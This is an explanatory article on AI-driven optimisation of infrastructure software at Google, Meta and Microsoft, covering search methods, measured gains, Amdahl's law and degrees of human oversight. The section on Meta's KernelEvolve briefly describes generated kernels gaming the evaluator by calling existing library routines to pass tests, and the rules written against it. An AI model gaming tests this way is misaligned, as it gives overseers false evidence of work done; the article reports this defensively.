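# Autonomous optimisation of critical infrastructure software: measured gains and human oversight

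## What is optimised, who decides, and how a gain is measured

Infrastructure software is the software that other services depend on, such as the programs that allocate a data centre's machines, store its data, route its traffic, compile its code and run its cooling plant. Autonomous optimisation means that a machine proposes, tests and selects changes to this software, or to its settings, against a stated objective, without a person directing each step. Engineers have used automatic tuners for years, and language models have more recently begun to write replacement code as well. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes the company's code-writing search system as a core component of Google's infrastructure. Pavlenko, Crivat and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) report in *Towards an AI Software Factory for Data Systems* that a dedicated team there runs a similar system on tens of code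 repositories.

### One web request

*The Production Environment at Google, from the Viewpoint of an SRE* traces a request through Google's machines, using a made-up service that finds every place where Shakespeare uses a given word. An SRE, or site reliability engineer, keeps services running. When a user opens the page, a load balancer, which spreads work over many servers, picks a server to receive the request. That server uses the load balancer to find a Shakespeare server with spare capacity. The Shakespeare server then uses the load balancer to find a lightly loaded back-end server, which reads the answer from a database called Bigtable. The whole process takes a few hundred milliseconds.

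Before the user arrives, Google's scheduler, Borg, packs programs onto machines based on each program's stated need for processors and memory. It avoids putting all the copies of one program in the same rack, where a single failed switch would cut them all off. If a copy malfunctions, Borg kills and restarts it, possibly on another machine.

The lowest layer consists of kernels, which are small, heavily used routines that each run one computation. (The core of an operating system is also called a kernel, but that is a different thing.) In the Shakespeare example, the servers pack their messages into a compact format and unpack them at every hop, and the packing code is a kernel. An optimiser might work on any of these layers, including the load balancer's choice of server, Borg's packing rule, the database's policy for rewriting its files, and the instructions inside the kernel. Each runs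 so often that a very small improvement can be worth having.

### Two meanings of "critical"

Engineers usually call software critical if a fleet (all the machines an operator runs) depends on it, whether or not a public authority classifies it as critical. Google warns in its chapter, for example, that a failing load balancer "would wreak havoc".

Critical infrastructure has a different meaning in law. The European Union's 2022 directive on the resilience of critical entities defines it as an asset, facility, network or system necessary for an essential service, meaning one that is crucial for vital societal functions, economic activities, public health and safety, or the environment. Each member state then identifies which organisations count as critical entities. In the United States, the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* traces the definition to a 2001 act, which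 covers systems and assets so vital that their loss would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, or public health or safety. *Critical Infrastructure Sectors*, a page from CISA, the US agency for cyber and infrastructure security, lists 16 sectors, including energy, water, communications and information technology.

The two meanings only partly overlap. A photo-sharing company's load balancer may be critical only to its engineers, while a pump controller at a waterworks may fall under the law without serving any computing fleet. Both meanings can apply in places like a cloud data centre. The EU Artificial Intelligence Act treats AI systems as high-risk if they serve as safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The European Commission gives the example of an AI system that controls the fire alarms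 in a cloud computing centre. An AI system that rewrites the scheduler in the same building has no such obvious safety function, even though a bad scheduler could take down far more services than a bad fire alarm.

Google's and Microsoft's published production gains come from their own computing fleets, so they mostly concern software that is critical in the engineers' sense. Some work has also begun to move towards the legally designated sectors. Google DeepMind applied its search to a power-flow problem from electricity grids, and the share of cases in which a trained model found a feasible solution rose from 14% to over 88%. This figure measures the model's performance, and the company does not claim that a grid operator runs it.

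### Search before release, and live control

Autonomous optimisation takes two forms, which put people in rather different positions.

One approach is to search for better code or settings away from the live system before release. The search generates candidates, and an evaluator, a program that scores them for correctness and performance, ranks them. The winner is then released like any other software change. AlphaEvolve works this way, using language models to write the candidates. Google Cloud now offers it to customers, who write a scoring function, let the system optimise against it, and deploy the resulting algorithm. The same approach applies to settings. According to *Performance Prediction for Large Systems via Text-to-Text Regression* (2025), Google regularly uses a tuning service called Vizier to adjust the parameters of the Borg scheduler.

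The other form is live control, in which a controller keeps adjusting the system while it runs. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a controller that reads thousands of sensors in a Google data centre every five minutes, predicts how much energy different actions would use, and sends the chosen action to the cooling plant.

A controller that issues instructions every five minutes does so 288 times a day. A reviewer can spend an afternoon reading a piece of code before it ships, but nobody will do that for each of 288 sets of instructions. The people who oversee a controller therefore have to do most of their work beforehand, by setting limits, or afterwards, by watching and stepping in.

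Some systems have features of both live control and search before release. *LAVA* (2024) describes a machine-learned model inside Borg that predicts how long each virtual machine (a simulated computer that runs on a shared physical one) will last, which helps Borg place it. The model influences placements continuously, as in live control, but Google compiles it into the scheduler program. A new model therefore arrives only with a new release, which starts with a canary release (a trial on a small share of machines). For oversight, this seems closer to search before release, because engineers have a fixed version to test.

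### Four degrees of authority

How much a system may do without asking is a separate matter, and four degrees cover most cases.

The least autonomous systems only give advice. In 2016, Google's cooling system made recommendations that operators vetted and carried out by hand. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) reported that this saved around 40% of the energy used by those cooling systems. The operators told Gamble and Gao that the recommendations took too much effort and supervision to implement, and asked whether they could get similar savings without the manual work.

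A system with more authority makes changes itself, but only after approval. *ECO* (2025) describes a Google system of the same name that searches the company's code for known inefficient patterns. A language model writes a fix and reviews its own work, automated tests run, and the change then goes to code review. Engineers monitor accepted changes in production and restore the previous version if performance gets worse.

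A system that acts unless stopped needs no approval, but somebody or something can still block it. Published examples are scarce. The nearest is probably what Google calls push-on-green, in which some projects send each new version to production automatically once it passes its tests. This example fits only loosely, because a failed test blocks the release and Google mentions no period in which an engineer could object. In a clearer, hypothetical example, a database tuner announces at noon the setting it will apply at one o'clock, and the engineer on duty has an hour to cancel it.

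Finally, a system can act alone within guardrails, which are fixed limits on what it may change or by how much, enforced outside the optimiser. Google's cooling controller has worked this way since 2018. Operators write a list of safety constraints, the plant's local control system checks every instruction again against its own constraints, and operators can switch the AI control off at any time. MIT Technology Review described the algorithm as managing the cooling "all by itself", whereas Gamble and Gao wrote of "expert supervision". Both descriptions are fair, because people set the limits but nobody approves the individual actions. Gamble and Gao deliberately kept those limits narrow and acknowledged that this meant giving up some energy savings.

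These degrees apply to individual steps more than to whole systems. In a project that uses push-on-green, a machine-written change may need a person's approval to enter the code repository and then reach production with no further approval. A company that promises human approval may mean approval at only one of those steps.

### Speed-up, Amdahl's law and savings across a fleet

The most common measure is speed-up, which is the old running time divided by the new running time. A speed-up of 1.25 means that the new version takes 20% less time. The phrase "25% faster" is ambiguous because it could mean a speed-up of 1.25 or 25% less time, which is a speed-up of 1.33.

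The bigger trap is that a routine is only part of a program. Suppose that the whole program takes 1 unit of time and the routine accounts for a fraction f of it. Make the routine s times as fast and its share shrinks from f to f/s, while the remaining 1 − f stays as it was. The new total is 1 − f + f/s. Subtract that from 1 and the result is one form of Amdahl's law, after the computer scientist Gene Amdahl, who presented the argument in 1967:

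total saving = f(1 − 1/s)

Take an invented program that runs for 100 seconds, 10 of them in one routine. An optimiser makes the routine twice as fast, so it now takes 5 seconds and the program takes 95. The routine has a speed-up of 2 and the whole has saved 5%. Larger speed-ups of the same routine soon stop mattering:

| Speed-up of the routine | Time saved in the routine | Time saved in the whole program, if f = 10% |
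|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 20% | 2% |
| 2 | 50% | 5% |
| 10 | 90% | 9% |
| 1,600 | 99.94% | 9.99% |

The formula can also be used backwards to check published claims. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the system sped up a kernel used in training the Gemini models by 23%, and that this cut total training time by 1%. These figures are consistent if the kernel took roughly a twentieth of the original training time. Its share would be about 5.3% if 23% means a speed-up of 1.23 times, or about 4.3% if it means 23% less time.

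For an operator, the savings that matter most financially are those across the whole fleet. Google DeepMind reports that a scheduling rule found by its search recovers, on average, 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. Even this small percentage would equal the work of 7,000 machines in a hypothetical fleet of a million identical ones. Amdahl's law applies here too, with f as the routine's share of the whole fleet's computing time, so optimising a routine that uses 0.5% of that time can save at most 0.5%.

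Some gains are hard to convert into other units. Google DeepMind reported in 2026 that the same search system reduced write amplification (the ratio of data written to storage to data in the original request) by 20% in Spanner, one of Google's databases. That may well save money and reduce disk wear, but it doesn't show how much faster a query runs.

Savings in engineer time are the hardest of these gains to measure. Google DeepMind also credits its system with finding better cache policies (rules for what to keep in fast memory) in two days, where people had previously needed months, but this comparison doesn't show how long people spent preparing the search. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), which examines how people use AlphaEvolve for mathematics, found that experts spent many months and significant effort working out which constraints and scores would steer it to valid solutions.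 Infrastructure problems may be easier to specify, since running time is an obvious score, but any measure of engineer time should still include that preparation.

Pavlenko and colleagues apply Amdahl's law to engineering work, observing that even a tenfold improvement in coding brings only modest overall gains because people must still choose targets, review changes and deal with incidents. If coding took 30% of the total effort (an invented share), making it ten times as fast would save 27% of the total. Their headline figure is 0.35 pull requests (code changes submitted for review) per engineer-hour, which they estimate is 4.7 times the manual rate. That figure counts only the 43% of the team's time spent applying the tool, not the 57% spent building the infrastructure and preparing repositories. Counting all the hours lowers the rate to about 0.15 an hour, roughly twice the manual rate.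 This lower rate understates the gain because some of the set-up work will serve later changes, so the fair number is probably somewhere between the two.

### Faster than what?

How impressive a speed-up is depends on the version it is measured against. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a simple untuned program takes 100 seconds, the version in production takes 10, the best expert-written version takes 6, and a machine-written version takes 5. The machine-written version is then 20 times as fast as the untuned program, twice as fast as the production version and 1.2 times as fast as the expert's. The operator's financial savings depend on the comparison with the production version, but only the comparison with the expert's version helps to show whether the machine did better than a skilled person.

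Searches often start from the weakest of these baselines. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* describes the initial program that a user gives AlphaEvolve as typically "a naive, non-optimized solution", so progress measured from the start of a run tends to look enormous. Pavlenko and colleagues list a 1,600-fold speed-up on an experimental log-structured merge tree (a way of organising a database's files) and a 2.6-fold speed-up on a database kernel that was already shipping in a Microsoft product. These took three and four hours of an engineer's time, respectively. The smaller speed-up is much better evidence of production value, and the gap is probably due to how much room for improvement the starting code had.

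A live controller usually has no alternative program running alongside it, so its operators may compare the plant's performance with its past performance. Gamble and Gao did this for cooling, measuring energy used per unit of cooling. Changes in weather or equipment can also affect the result.

### Estimated before release, measured after it

Operators cannot try thousands of half-finished schedulers on live customers, so optimisers do most of their learning in simulation. Google's simulator for Borg, which *Performance Prediction for Large Systems via Text-to-Text Regression* calls a digital twin, loads saved states of real clusters, runs the scheduling algorithm on them and computes how much work the machines would complete. Pavlenko and colleagues build smaller simulators that run only the code under study and imitate the parts around it. They have a language model write these simulators,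 which they call "vibe-coding", then compare the simulators' behaviour with production and revise them until the match is acceptable.

A saving estimated this way can differ from the real one for several reasons. Recorded demand is past demand, and it cannot show how users would respond to a faster service. The imitated parts may leave out a source of delay, such as contention for memory. A search also keeps whichever candidate scored highest, and when scores are noisy, the highest score is partly luck. The optimiser may also slow the system down, which is best checked in the live system. Google did this for its virtual-machine model, and *LAVA* reports 9 millionths of a second per prediction, too little to notice alongside the scheduler's other work.

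Measurement after release captures all of these effects, but it also captures the effects of other changes that reach the fleet in the same weeks. Comparing updated machines with others running the old version at the same time separates out much of the effect of those changes, which a before-and-after comparison cannot do.

It therefore matters whether a company is quoting a gain from production or an estimate based on benchmarks. Google's 0.7% refers to a rule that had been in production for more than a year when Google DeepMind published the figure. Pavlenko and colleagues ran their search on 45 open-source systems, found an average gain of 13.8% on the best 20, and estimated savings of $230 million to $616 million a year if those gains reached a tenth of production installations. They multiplied benchmark results by a guess at how many machines run each program and by an assumed rate of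 adoption, and they acknowledge that the estimate could be off by a factor of 10 to 100. Dividing the low estimate by 100 leaves $2.3 million a year, still far more than the roughly $100,000 spent on language-model fees, though those fees exclude the cost of reviewing and releasing the changes.

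## Algorithms and kernels found by automated search

Google, Meta and Microsoft all use language models to search for faster infrastructure code, and each has published figures for its gains. Their systems use evolutionary search or something close to it, repeatedly altering the best candidates so far, scoring the results and keeping the better ones. Researchers have evolved programs this way for decades, and automatic searches for the fastest version of a short routine go back to the 1980s. The older evolutionary systems could only make the kinds of change that someone had specified by hand, such as swapping two instructions. A language model can propose any edit a programmer might type, and its proposals tend to make more sense than random ones.

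### How AlphaEvolve searches

Google DeepMind's white paper on AlphaEvolve describes a loop that needs two things from an engineer: a seed program and an evaluator. The engineer marks the blocks of the seed that the search may change, and everything outside them stays fixed. The seed has to run, but it can be as crude as a function that always returns the same number. The loop then goes as follows:

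1. The system picks an earlier program from its database as the parent, along with a few others as inspiration.
2. It builds a prompt from the code and scores of these programs, plus instructions and any background that the engineer has supplied, such as a research paper.
3. A language model replies with edits. Each edit quotes a stretch of the parent's code and gives the text that should replace it.
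4. The system applies the edits to make a child program.
5. The evaluator runs the child and returns one or more scores.
6. If the child looks promising, it joins the database with its scores, and the loop begins again.

The 2025 version of AlphaEvolve used two Gemini models to write candidate programs: a small, fast one that let the system try more ideas, and a larger one that occasionally produced better ones. Evaluating a candidate can take far more computing than writing it. AlphaEvolve can use around 100 hours of computing to test a single candidate, so engineers can order the tests from easiest to hardest and reject candidates that fail an easy test before running the tests that need more computing.

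If AlphaEvolve always chose its current best program as the parent for new ones, it would soon fill its database with near-copies and stop improving. It combines two older methods to prevent this. An island model keeps several populations apart and lets them exchange programs only occasionally, so one early success can't take over all of them. MAP-Elites, the second method, groups programs by traits other than their score and keeps the best program in each group. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which describes the system's use on encryption code, gives program length and code complexity as examples of these traits. A short program that scores slightly worse than a long one can therefore survive and become the parent of a program better than either.

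Google DeepMind tested whether these parts are needed by removing them one at a time. In one variant, the model received the same seed program every time, so no candidate could build on an earlier one. Other variants left out the background material or the larger model. Every variant did worse than the full system. The test covered two mathematical problems, with three runs of each, so it supports the general design but does not show how much evolution contributed to any of the infrastructure results.

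### A scheduling rule for Borg

The best-documented production result is a rule for Borg, Google's scheduler. A machine that has run out of memory can't take another job even if half its processors are idle, and engineers call those idle processors stranded. Memory can be stranded in the same way when a machine runs out of free processors.

Borg finds the machines that could run a waiting job, ranks them using a scoring function and other objectives, and sends the job to the highest-ranked one. AlphaEvolve started from the scoring function already in production and searched for a better one. The function only ranks machines that Borg has already found able to run the job, so a bad candidate could waste capacity but couldn't put a job on a machine too small to hold it.

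The winning function is only a few lines long. Let c be the share of a machine's free processor capacity that the job would use, and let m be the share of its free memory. (The code calls these shares "residuals", which is confusing because the word normally means what is left over.) The function is:

score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

All four terms are positive, so the score is always negative, and the best machine is the one whose score is closest to zero. The terms c and m are small when the machine has plenty of room. The terms m/c and c/m add up to 2 when c and m are equal and to more than 2 when they differ, so they penalise a machine on which the job would use up one resource faster than the other.

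Take an invented job that needs 2 processors and 8 GB of memory, and two machines with room for it:

| | Machine A | Machine B |
|---|---|---|
| Free processors | 4 | 8 |
| Free memory | 16 GB | 80 GB |
| c | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| m | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| c + m | 1.0 | 0.35 |
| m/c + c/m | 2.0 | 2.9 |
| Score | −3.0 | −3.25 |

The job goes to machine A, even though B has more of both resources free. Four jobs like this one would use all of B's processors and leave 48 GB of its memory unusable, so it makes sense to keep B for a job that needs a lot of memory. The score also depends on how much of the free resources the job would take, not only on balance. A third machine with 20 free processors and 80 GB of free memory would score −2.2 and beat A, because the job would take only a tenth of each.

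Google DeepMind scored the candidates in a simulator that used historical snapshots of workloads and capacity across the fleet. It then tested the winner on recent workloads that the search had not seen, to guard against a rule that suited only the old snapshots. The new rule beat the production rule on the recent workloads, and Google released it to the whole fleet. According to Google DeepMind, measurements after release confirmed the simulator's results and showed that the rule recovers, on average, 0.7% of Google's computing resources, which would otherwise be stranded.

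This is stronger evidence than most companies offer, because the baseline was the rule in production, the test data were fresh, and the result was measured afterwards. However, Google DeepMind gives neither the simulator's forecast nor a margin of error, and it doesn't explain how it separated the rule's effect from other changes in the fleet. After the full rollout, no machines were left on the old rule for comparison, unless Google held some back for a while. With a gain of only 0.7%, a shift in the mix of jobs could plausibly hide or exaggerate the effect.

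Even if the true figure is somewhat lower, the search almost certainly saved more computing time than it used. AlphaEvolve typically needs thousands of candidates, whereas its predecessor, FunSearch, needed millions. If it tried 2,000 candidates at 100 machine-hours each, which is probably far too high for a simulator run, the search used 200,000 machine-hours. In a hypothetical fleet of a million machines, a 0.7% gain saves 168,000 machine-hours a day, so it would take just over a day to save as much as the search used. A company with 1,000 machines would save 168 machine-hours a day and would need more than three years to make up for the same search.

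Google's alternative was to train a neural network by trial and error (deep reinforcement learning) to choose machines. It preferred AlphaEvolve's code partly because the code performed better, and partly because engineers could more easily interpret, debug, predict and deploy it. If the rule puts a job on an unexpected machine, an engineer can work out the scores by hand, as in the table. It is more debatable whether this amounts to understanding how the rule behaves across a whole fleet.

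### Gemini's kernel and the attention code

Training a Gemini model involves multiplying large matrices, which the chip does in smaller blocks called tiles. Badly chosen tile sizes waste time moving data, and the best size depends on the shape of the matrices and the design of the chip. AlphaEvolve searched for a rule that picks tile sizes. Google DeepMind collected realistic matrix shapes from users of the matrix multiplication kernel, gave half of them to the search and kept the other half for testing. It measured running times on real TPUs, which are Google's own AI chips. Letting the search change only the tiling, and not the mathematical operation, protected the kernel's correctness.

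The new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average than an expert-designed rule did, and it shortened Gemini's training by 1%. By Amdahl's law, these figures imply that the kernel took about 5% of training time, though the 1% is presumably rounded, so the true share could be from about 3% to 8%. Because the share is so small, further work on this kernel could shorten training only slightly. Google DeepMind calls the 1% a "corresponding" reduction, so it is unclear whether anyone timed whole training runs or calculated the figure from the kernel's share.

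The claim about engineers' time is even vaguer. The white paper reports that the search cut several months of engineering effort to days, while Google DeepMind's announcement, published the same week, says it cut weeks to days.

AlphaEvolve also optimised FlashAttention, a widely used kernel for the step in which a language model relates each word to the others. It edited a low-level form of the code that a compiler had already heavily optimised and that engineers don't normally edit directly. The kernel became 32% faster, and the code that prepares its inputs and outputs became 15% faster. Google DeepMind compared every edit with the original code on random inputs, and human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all possible inputs. The result is evidence that compilers leave room for improvement, but it is weaker evidence that Google saved money, because it applies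 to one configuration of one model and the company doesn't claim to have put it into production.

### A circuit and a database

Errors in a chip are much harder to fix after manufacture than errors in software, so Google tested AlphaEvolve's change to a TPU more strictly. AlphaEvolve rewrote part of an arithmetic circuit in Verilog, the language that hardware engineers use, and removed some unnecessary bits. The new circuit had to pass verification that it still worked correctly, and TPU designers also checked it before Google integrated it into an upcoming chip.

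The gain was probably small, because the software that turns Verilog into a physical design independently found the same improvement. The finished chip would presumably have had it anyway. Google DeepMind describes the benefit as finding the improvement earlier, in a language that engineers can read, which is reasonable but a much more modest benefit than a better chip.

In 2026, Google DeepMind quoted its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, describing an AlphaEvolve circuit as "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that it went into the next generation of TPUs. This may be a different circuit from the one with spare bits removed, since that change is not especially counterintuitive. The company gives no figures for the area or power saved in either case.

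The 2026 announcement also reports a 20% reduction in write amplification in the Spanner database. Spanner stores data in a log-structured merge tree, which writes new data to fresh files and merges the files later. Each merge, called compaction, rewrites some of the data. AlphaEvolve refined the rules that govern compaction. In a hypothetical case where each gigabyte from a customer had previously caused 10 GB of writing, it would now cause 8 GB.

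A database can write less by merging files less often, but it then has more files to search during each read. The 20% reduction is therefore hard to interpret without the reading speed, the starting value and the workload, none of which Google DeepMind gives. The company also credits AlphaEvolve with "insights" that led to new compiler strategies, which reduced the storage that software takes up by nearly 9%. That figure is not a Spanner result, although it appears in the same paragraph as one.

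### Kernels for Meta's own chips

Meta has a different problem, the number of kernels it needs. *KernelEvolve* (KernelEvolve Team at Meta, 2026) describes an advertising business that runs more than 1,500 ranking models on NVIDIA and AMD chips and on Meta's own MTIA chips. Every kernel needs a separate version for each kind of chip. Writing one takes an expert two to eight weeks, and new hardware generations arrive every 12 to 18 months.

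The team's system, also called KernelEvolve, searches a tree in which each node is one version of a kernel. A version's score is the running time of a baseline from PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, divided by the version's own running time. A version that crashes or gives wrong answers scores zero. In one set of published runs, the first ten versions were independent drafts. Later versions built on earlier ones, and their prompts included error messages and timing data from their ancestors. The system can choose which version to build on next in several ways, including evolutionary selection and Monte Carlo tree search, which splits the search between promising branches and less explored ones. In a run of 300 steps on a convolution kernel (a routine that slides a small filter along a sequence), the best version was about 3.4 times as fast as the early drafts.

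Meta's MTIA chip is proprietary and hardly appears in public text. Without help, language models write code meant for a graphics processor, which either fails to compile or gives wrong answers on MTIA. Meta addresses this with a knowledge base of at least 100 documents about the different kinds of hardware. If a compiler error mentions an MTIA instruction that the model has misused, the system adds the relevant documentation to the next prompt. The model needs no retraining, so the same approach should work for the next chip once someone has documented it.

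The knowledge base also contains rules against cheating. For example, a generated kernel may not just call an existing library routine, because it would pass the correctness tests without containing any new work. This would be gaming the evaluator, which means scoring well by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the task better.

KernelEvolve produced correct kernels for all 250 problems in KernelBench, a public set of kernel-writing tasks, and for 160 basic PyTorch operations on each of three kinds of chip, or 480 combinations. For those 480, "correct" means that the outputs matched PyTorch's within a small tolerance on the test inputs. This is good evidence that the system can cover many operations on unfamiliar hardware, but it doesn't prove that a kernel is right for every input or show that the kernels are fast. The team plots the progress of six of the operations, and only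 four ended up faster than PyTorch. The kernel for addition reached 0.70 times PyTorch's speed.

### Up to 17 times faster than PyTorch

Meta's headline speed-ups for production work range from 1.25 to 17 times. The 17-fold speed-up is for a normalisation step on MTIA, where PyTorch is a weak baseline. PyTorch has to handle any input on many kinds of chip, while KernelEvolve tunes each kernel for the sizes that Meta's models use. PyTorch also tends to run a calculation as several kernels in a row, each writing its results to main memory for the next to read back. KernelEvolve often merges these kernels. MTIA's library of ready-made kernels is also less mature than NVIDIA's.

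For one convolution, the team included a stronger baseline as well, a common trick that reshapes the data so that the chip maker's best two-dimensional routine can process it. Much of the gain disappears on some chips:

| Chip | Speed-up over the plain PyTorch routine | Speed-up over the reshaping trick |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA A100 | 1.77 | 1.35 |
| NVIDIA H100 | 2.30 | 1.62 |
| AMD MI300 | 1.75 | 1.25 |
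| AMD MI350 | 2.54 | 1.06 |
| Meta MTIA v3 | 6.54 | 4.71 |

An expert's hand-written kernel for the same sizes would be an even harder test. On MTIA, even the comparison with the stronger baseline may mostly reflect how much work the standard library still needed.

The headline figures include a 2.5-fold speed-up for part of a model called InterFormer. *KernelEvolve* reports speed-ups of that size only for batches of 256 items or fewer. The production models use batches of 1,024, for which the speed-up is between 1.2-fold and 1.4-fold. Specialised kernels can also be slower than the standard ones. On one large input outside its target range, the H100 convolution kernel took about twice as long as the reshaping trick. Meta uses the standard routine wherever the generated one is slower, so the slow cases shouldn't reach users.

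Meta's blog post *KernelEvolve* (2026) reports over 60% more inference throughput (requests served in a given time) for the Andromeda advertising model on NVIDIA chips, and over 25% more training throughput for an advertising model on MTIA. These figures are more useful than kernel speed-ups because they cover whole models, including the parts the search didn't touch. With 60% more throughput, the same traffic needs 37.5% fewer machines. By Amdahl's law, the improved kernels must have accounted for at least 37.5% of Andromeda's running time, a far larger share than the Gemini kernel's. The gain still depends on how well Meta's engineers had tuned the old version.

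### When a kernel is missing

Meta generates kernels partly for speed and partly so that its advertising models can run entirely on its MTIA chips. A model has to prepare its input data before it can rank anything, and Meta uses more than 200 operations for this. If even one of them lacks an MTIA version, Meta has to either prepare the data on a separate group of ordinary processors and send the results across the network, or delay the model until somebody writes the kernel.

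*KernelEvolve* measures the delay this detour adds for one production model. Using a separate group of processors raised the median latency from 39 ms to 58 ms. The 99th-percentile latency, the time within which 99 out of 100 requests finish, rose from 61 ms to 97 ms. Meta allows less than 100 ms for the whole job, so the detour leaves almost no spare time.

In the faster arrangement, the machine that sent the request prepared the data itself, without using an MTIA kernel, so generated kernels did not produce the 36 ms difference. The comparison shows how much time the extra network trip adds and suggests how much Meta could save if every operation ran on the chip. It also explains why a new kernel that is correct but mediocre can help Meta more than a large speed-up of an existing one.

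### Hundreds of megawatts

Meta (2026) also describes agents that look for waste across the company's wider software. Some handle regressions, which are changes that make performance worse. A tool called FBDetect detects thousands of these every week, some as small as 0.005%, and traces them to the pull requests that caused them. In the past, engineers often reversed the change, which slowed development, or ignored the regression, which wasted machines. An agent now reads the code responsible, applies written advice from experienced engineers and drafts a fix, which it sends for review to the engineer who made the original change.

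Other agents write code improvements at an engineer's request. The engineer picks an opportunity from a list, and the agent puts a proposed change in the engineer's editor, ready to apply with one click. Engineers therefore choose what to work on and whether to accept the result. Like Google's ECO, the agent follows a known pattern instead of generating hundreds of candidates as evolutionary search does.

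Meta says that the programme has recovered hundreds of megawatts of power. That figure covers the whole programme, which has existed for years and includes a great deal of human work. Meta says only that the AI systems "contribute" to it and doesn't give their share. Meta also says that the agents can reduce about 10 hours of investigation to about 30 minutes. This is what automated diagnosis can achieve, not an average, and it excludes the time people spend on review. Neither figure measures how many of the agents' fixes engineers accepted.

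### How Microsoft chooses its targets

With AlphaEvolve, a person decides what to optimise. Pavlenko and colleagues at Microsoft have automated part of that decision with an agent called Hotspan. An engineer gives Hotspan a vague goal, such as making a service faster, and the agent turns it into a measurable one, such as reducing query time, with limits on other things such as cost. The engineer can correct this measurable goal. Hotspan then searches production measurements, the code and past reviews for promising targets.

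Hotspan ranks the targets by their expected return. It weighs how often the code runs and how much faster it could become against language-model fees, testing, the risk of breaking something that many customers use, and the effort a reviewer will need to understand the change. Targets with weak evidence rank lower. Including the reviewer's effort seems particularly sensible, because a search that produces changes faster than people can read them doesn't help much. Finally, Hotspan packages each target with tests and benchmarks, and the engineer can adjust the package before the search begins.

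A system called Darwin runs the search. Each change is a full working session in which a coding agent edits its own copy of the repository, runs the tests, reads the errors, fixes them and records what it learned. In AlphaEvolve, by contrast, the language model only writes an edit, and the evaluator tests it. Darwin turns the agents' notes into a shared list of possible improvements. Other agents add ideas from the research literature, refine the list and match each idea with a program it might improve. The list keeps dozens of agents from rediscovering the same trick. In one search, Darwin produced more than 40 versions of a database kernel, and the best one combined five separate optimisations.

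Pavlenko and colleagues claim that Darwin is up to 22 times as efficient in its use of tokens, the fragments of text that language model providers charge for. The evidence comes from circle packing, a mathematical puzzle about fitting circles into a shape. The paper first gives 22 as the comparison with OpenEvolve, an open-source imitation of AlphaEvolve, but later says Darwin costs 17 times less than OpenEvolve and 22 times less than MAP-Elites. Either number would be impressive, but one puzzle is weak evidence of what it would cost to improve a database.

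### What Autoperf delivered

Autoperf is the version of these tools that Microsoft uses in production. It adds an automated reviewer that checks each change for faults, and Autoperf's output then goes into engineers' ordinary review queues. Microsoft would also like to test changes on shadow traffic, but setting that up remains largely manual.

The median pull request from the Autoperf team improved its target by a factor of 1.72, and the top tenth improved theirs by a factor of at least 10. These figures mix several kinds of gain, including response time, throughput and memory use, so the median doesn't describe any one of them. They also apply only to the target, not the whole service. If a routine takes 5% of a service's running time, making it 1.72 times as fast saves about 2% of the total. Microsoft doesn't report how large the targets were, so outsiders can't convert the median into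 an overall saving like Google's 0.7%.

The team produced 0.35 pull requests per engineer-hour, or roughly one every three hours, and estimates that an engineer working by hand would need more than 13 hours for each. This 4.7-fold advantage counts only the 43% of the team's time spent on applications, and it falls to about twofold when all of the team's time is counted. The same correction cuts Autoperf's reported productivity advantage over the best ordinary coding agents from threefold to about 1.3-fold, before any allowance for reusable set-up work. Pavlenko and colleagues don't report how many of the pull requests reviewers accepted.

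The trial on 45 open-source systems is the more informative test of Darwin, because Microsoft reports how many systems it tried. Each system had a budget of $2,500 for language-model fees, and Darwin found some improvement in every one. The 13.8% average gain covers only the best 20. The average for all 45 must be lower, and would be about 6% if the other 25 gained almost nothing. The results also come from the best version of each system, so some of the gain may be luck.

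Even so, a gain of 6% or more on widely used software for a few thousand dollars per system would be a good return. This gain is much smaller than Autoperf's median gain, probably because many people had already tuned the open-source systems and the Autoperf team could choose targets with more room for improvement.

### What the companies leave out

The most obvious gap in the reporting is failed attempts. Google DeepMind reports that AlphaEvolve was applied to more than 50 mathematical problems, matched the best known answer in about 75% of them and beat it in about 20%. For Google's infrastructure, the same white paper describes four successes but not how many problems the team tried, so the success rate could be four in five or four in a hundred. Pavlenko and colleagues acknowledge that they may have introduced a related bias by instinctively picking problems that suited Darwin.

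The main production figures also lack confidence intervals, which are ranges that show how far a result might be due to chance. This matters little for a kernel that runs 17 times as fast, but a great deal for a saving of 0.7% or 1%. A very large fleet can make such a small saving measurable, so the figures may well be accurate, but readers have no way to check them.

Outside researchers have so far tested the search method but not the production gains. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) lists several open-source successors to AlphaEvolve. *CodeEvolve* (2025) introduces another, which matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9 benchmarks. This is decent evidence that the method works outside Google, at least on well-defined algorithmic problems. It can't confirm the effect of Google's rule change in Borg, because only Google has the fleet and the measurements.

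The customer results that Google DeepMind publishes are not independent checks either. The company says, for example, that the payments firm Klarna used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest models. Google sells the service that Klarna used, and it gives no details of the test. Anyone can copy the Borg scoring function from the white paper and try it on another cluster, but the result would depend on that cluster's mix of jobs.

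## A year of machine-written changes at Google

Google has published much more about the failures of ECO, its system for fixing known inefficient patterns in code, than about those of AlphaEvolve. The paper *ECO* gives the number of changes that failed validation, the number that reviewers rejected, and the number that Google reversed after release. Its first version appeared in March 2025 and covered about a year of changes. A revised version appeared in July 2026 at OSDI, a computer systems conference.

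ECO has made more than 6,400 commits (changes recorded in the code's history) and altered more than 25,000 lines, or about four per commit. A small team chooses which patterns to target and which prompts to use. ECO works through the code automatically, and the team steps in when something goes wrong.

### Learning from past fixes

Google keeps billions of lines of code in one repository, along with the history of every change. ECO's team searched this history for commits that had made programs faster. They looked for phrases such as "speed up" in the engineers' notes, for benchmark results, and for fixes featured in internal newsletters. The search produced a dataset of about 55,000 commits, each with the code before and after the fix.

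The team sorted the fixes into categories, and published detailed results for three of them:

- Copy: the program duplicates an object when it could refer to the original.
- Map: the program looks up the same entry in a table several times when once would do.
- Vector: the program builds a list without first reserving enough memory for it.

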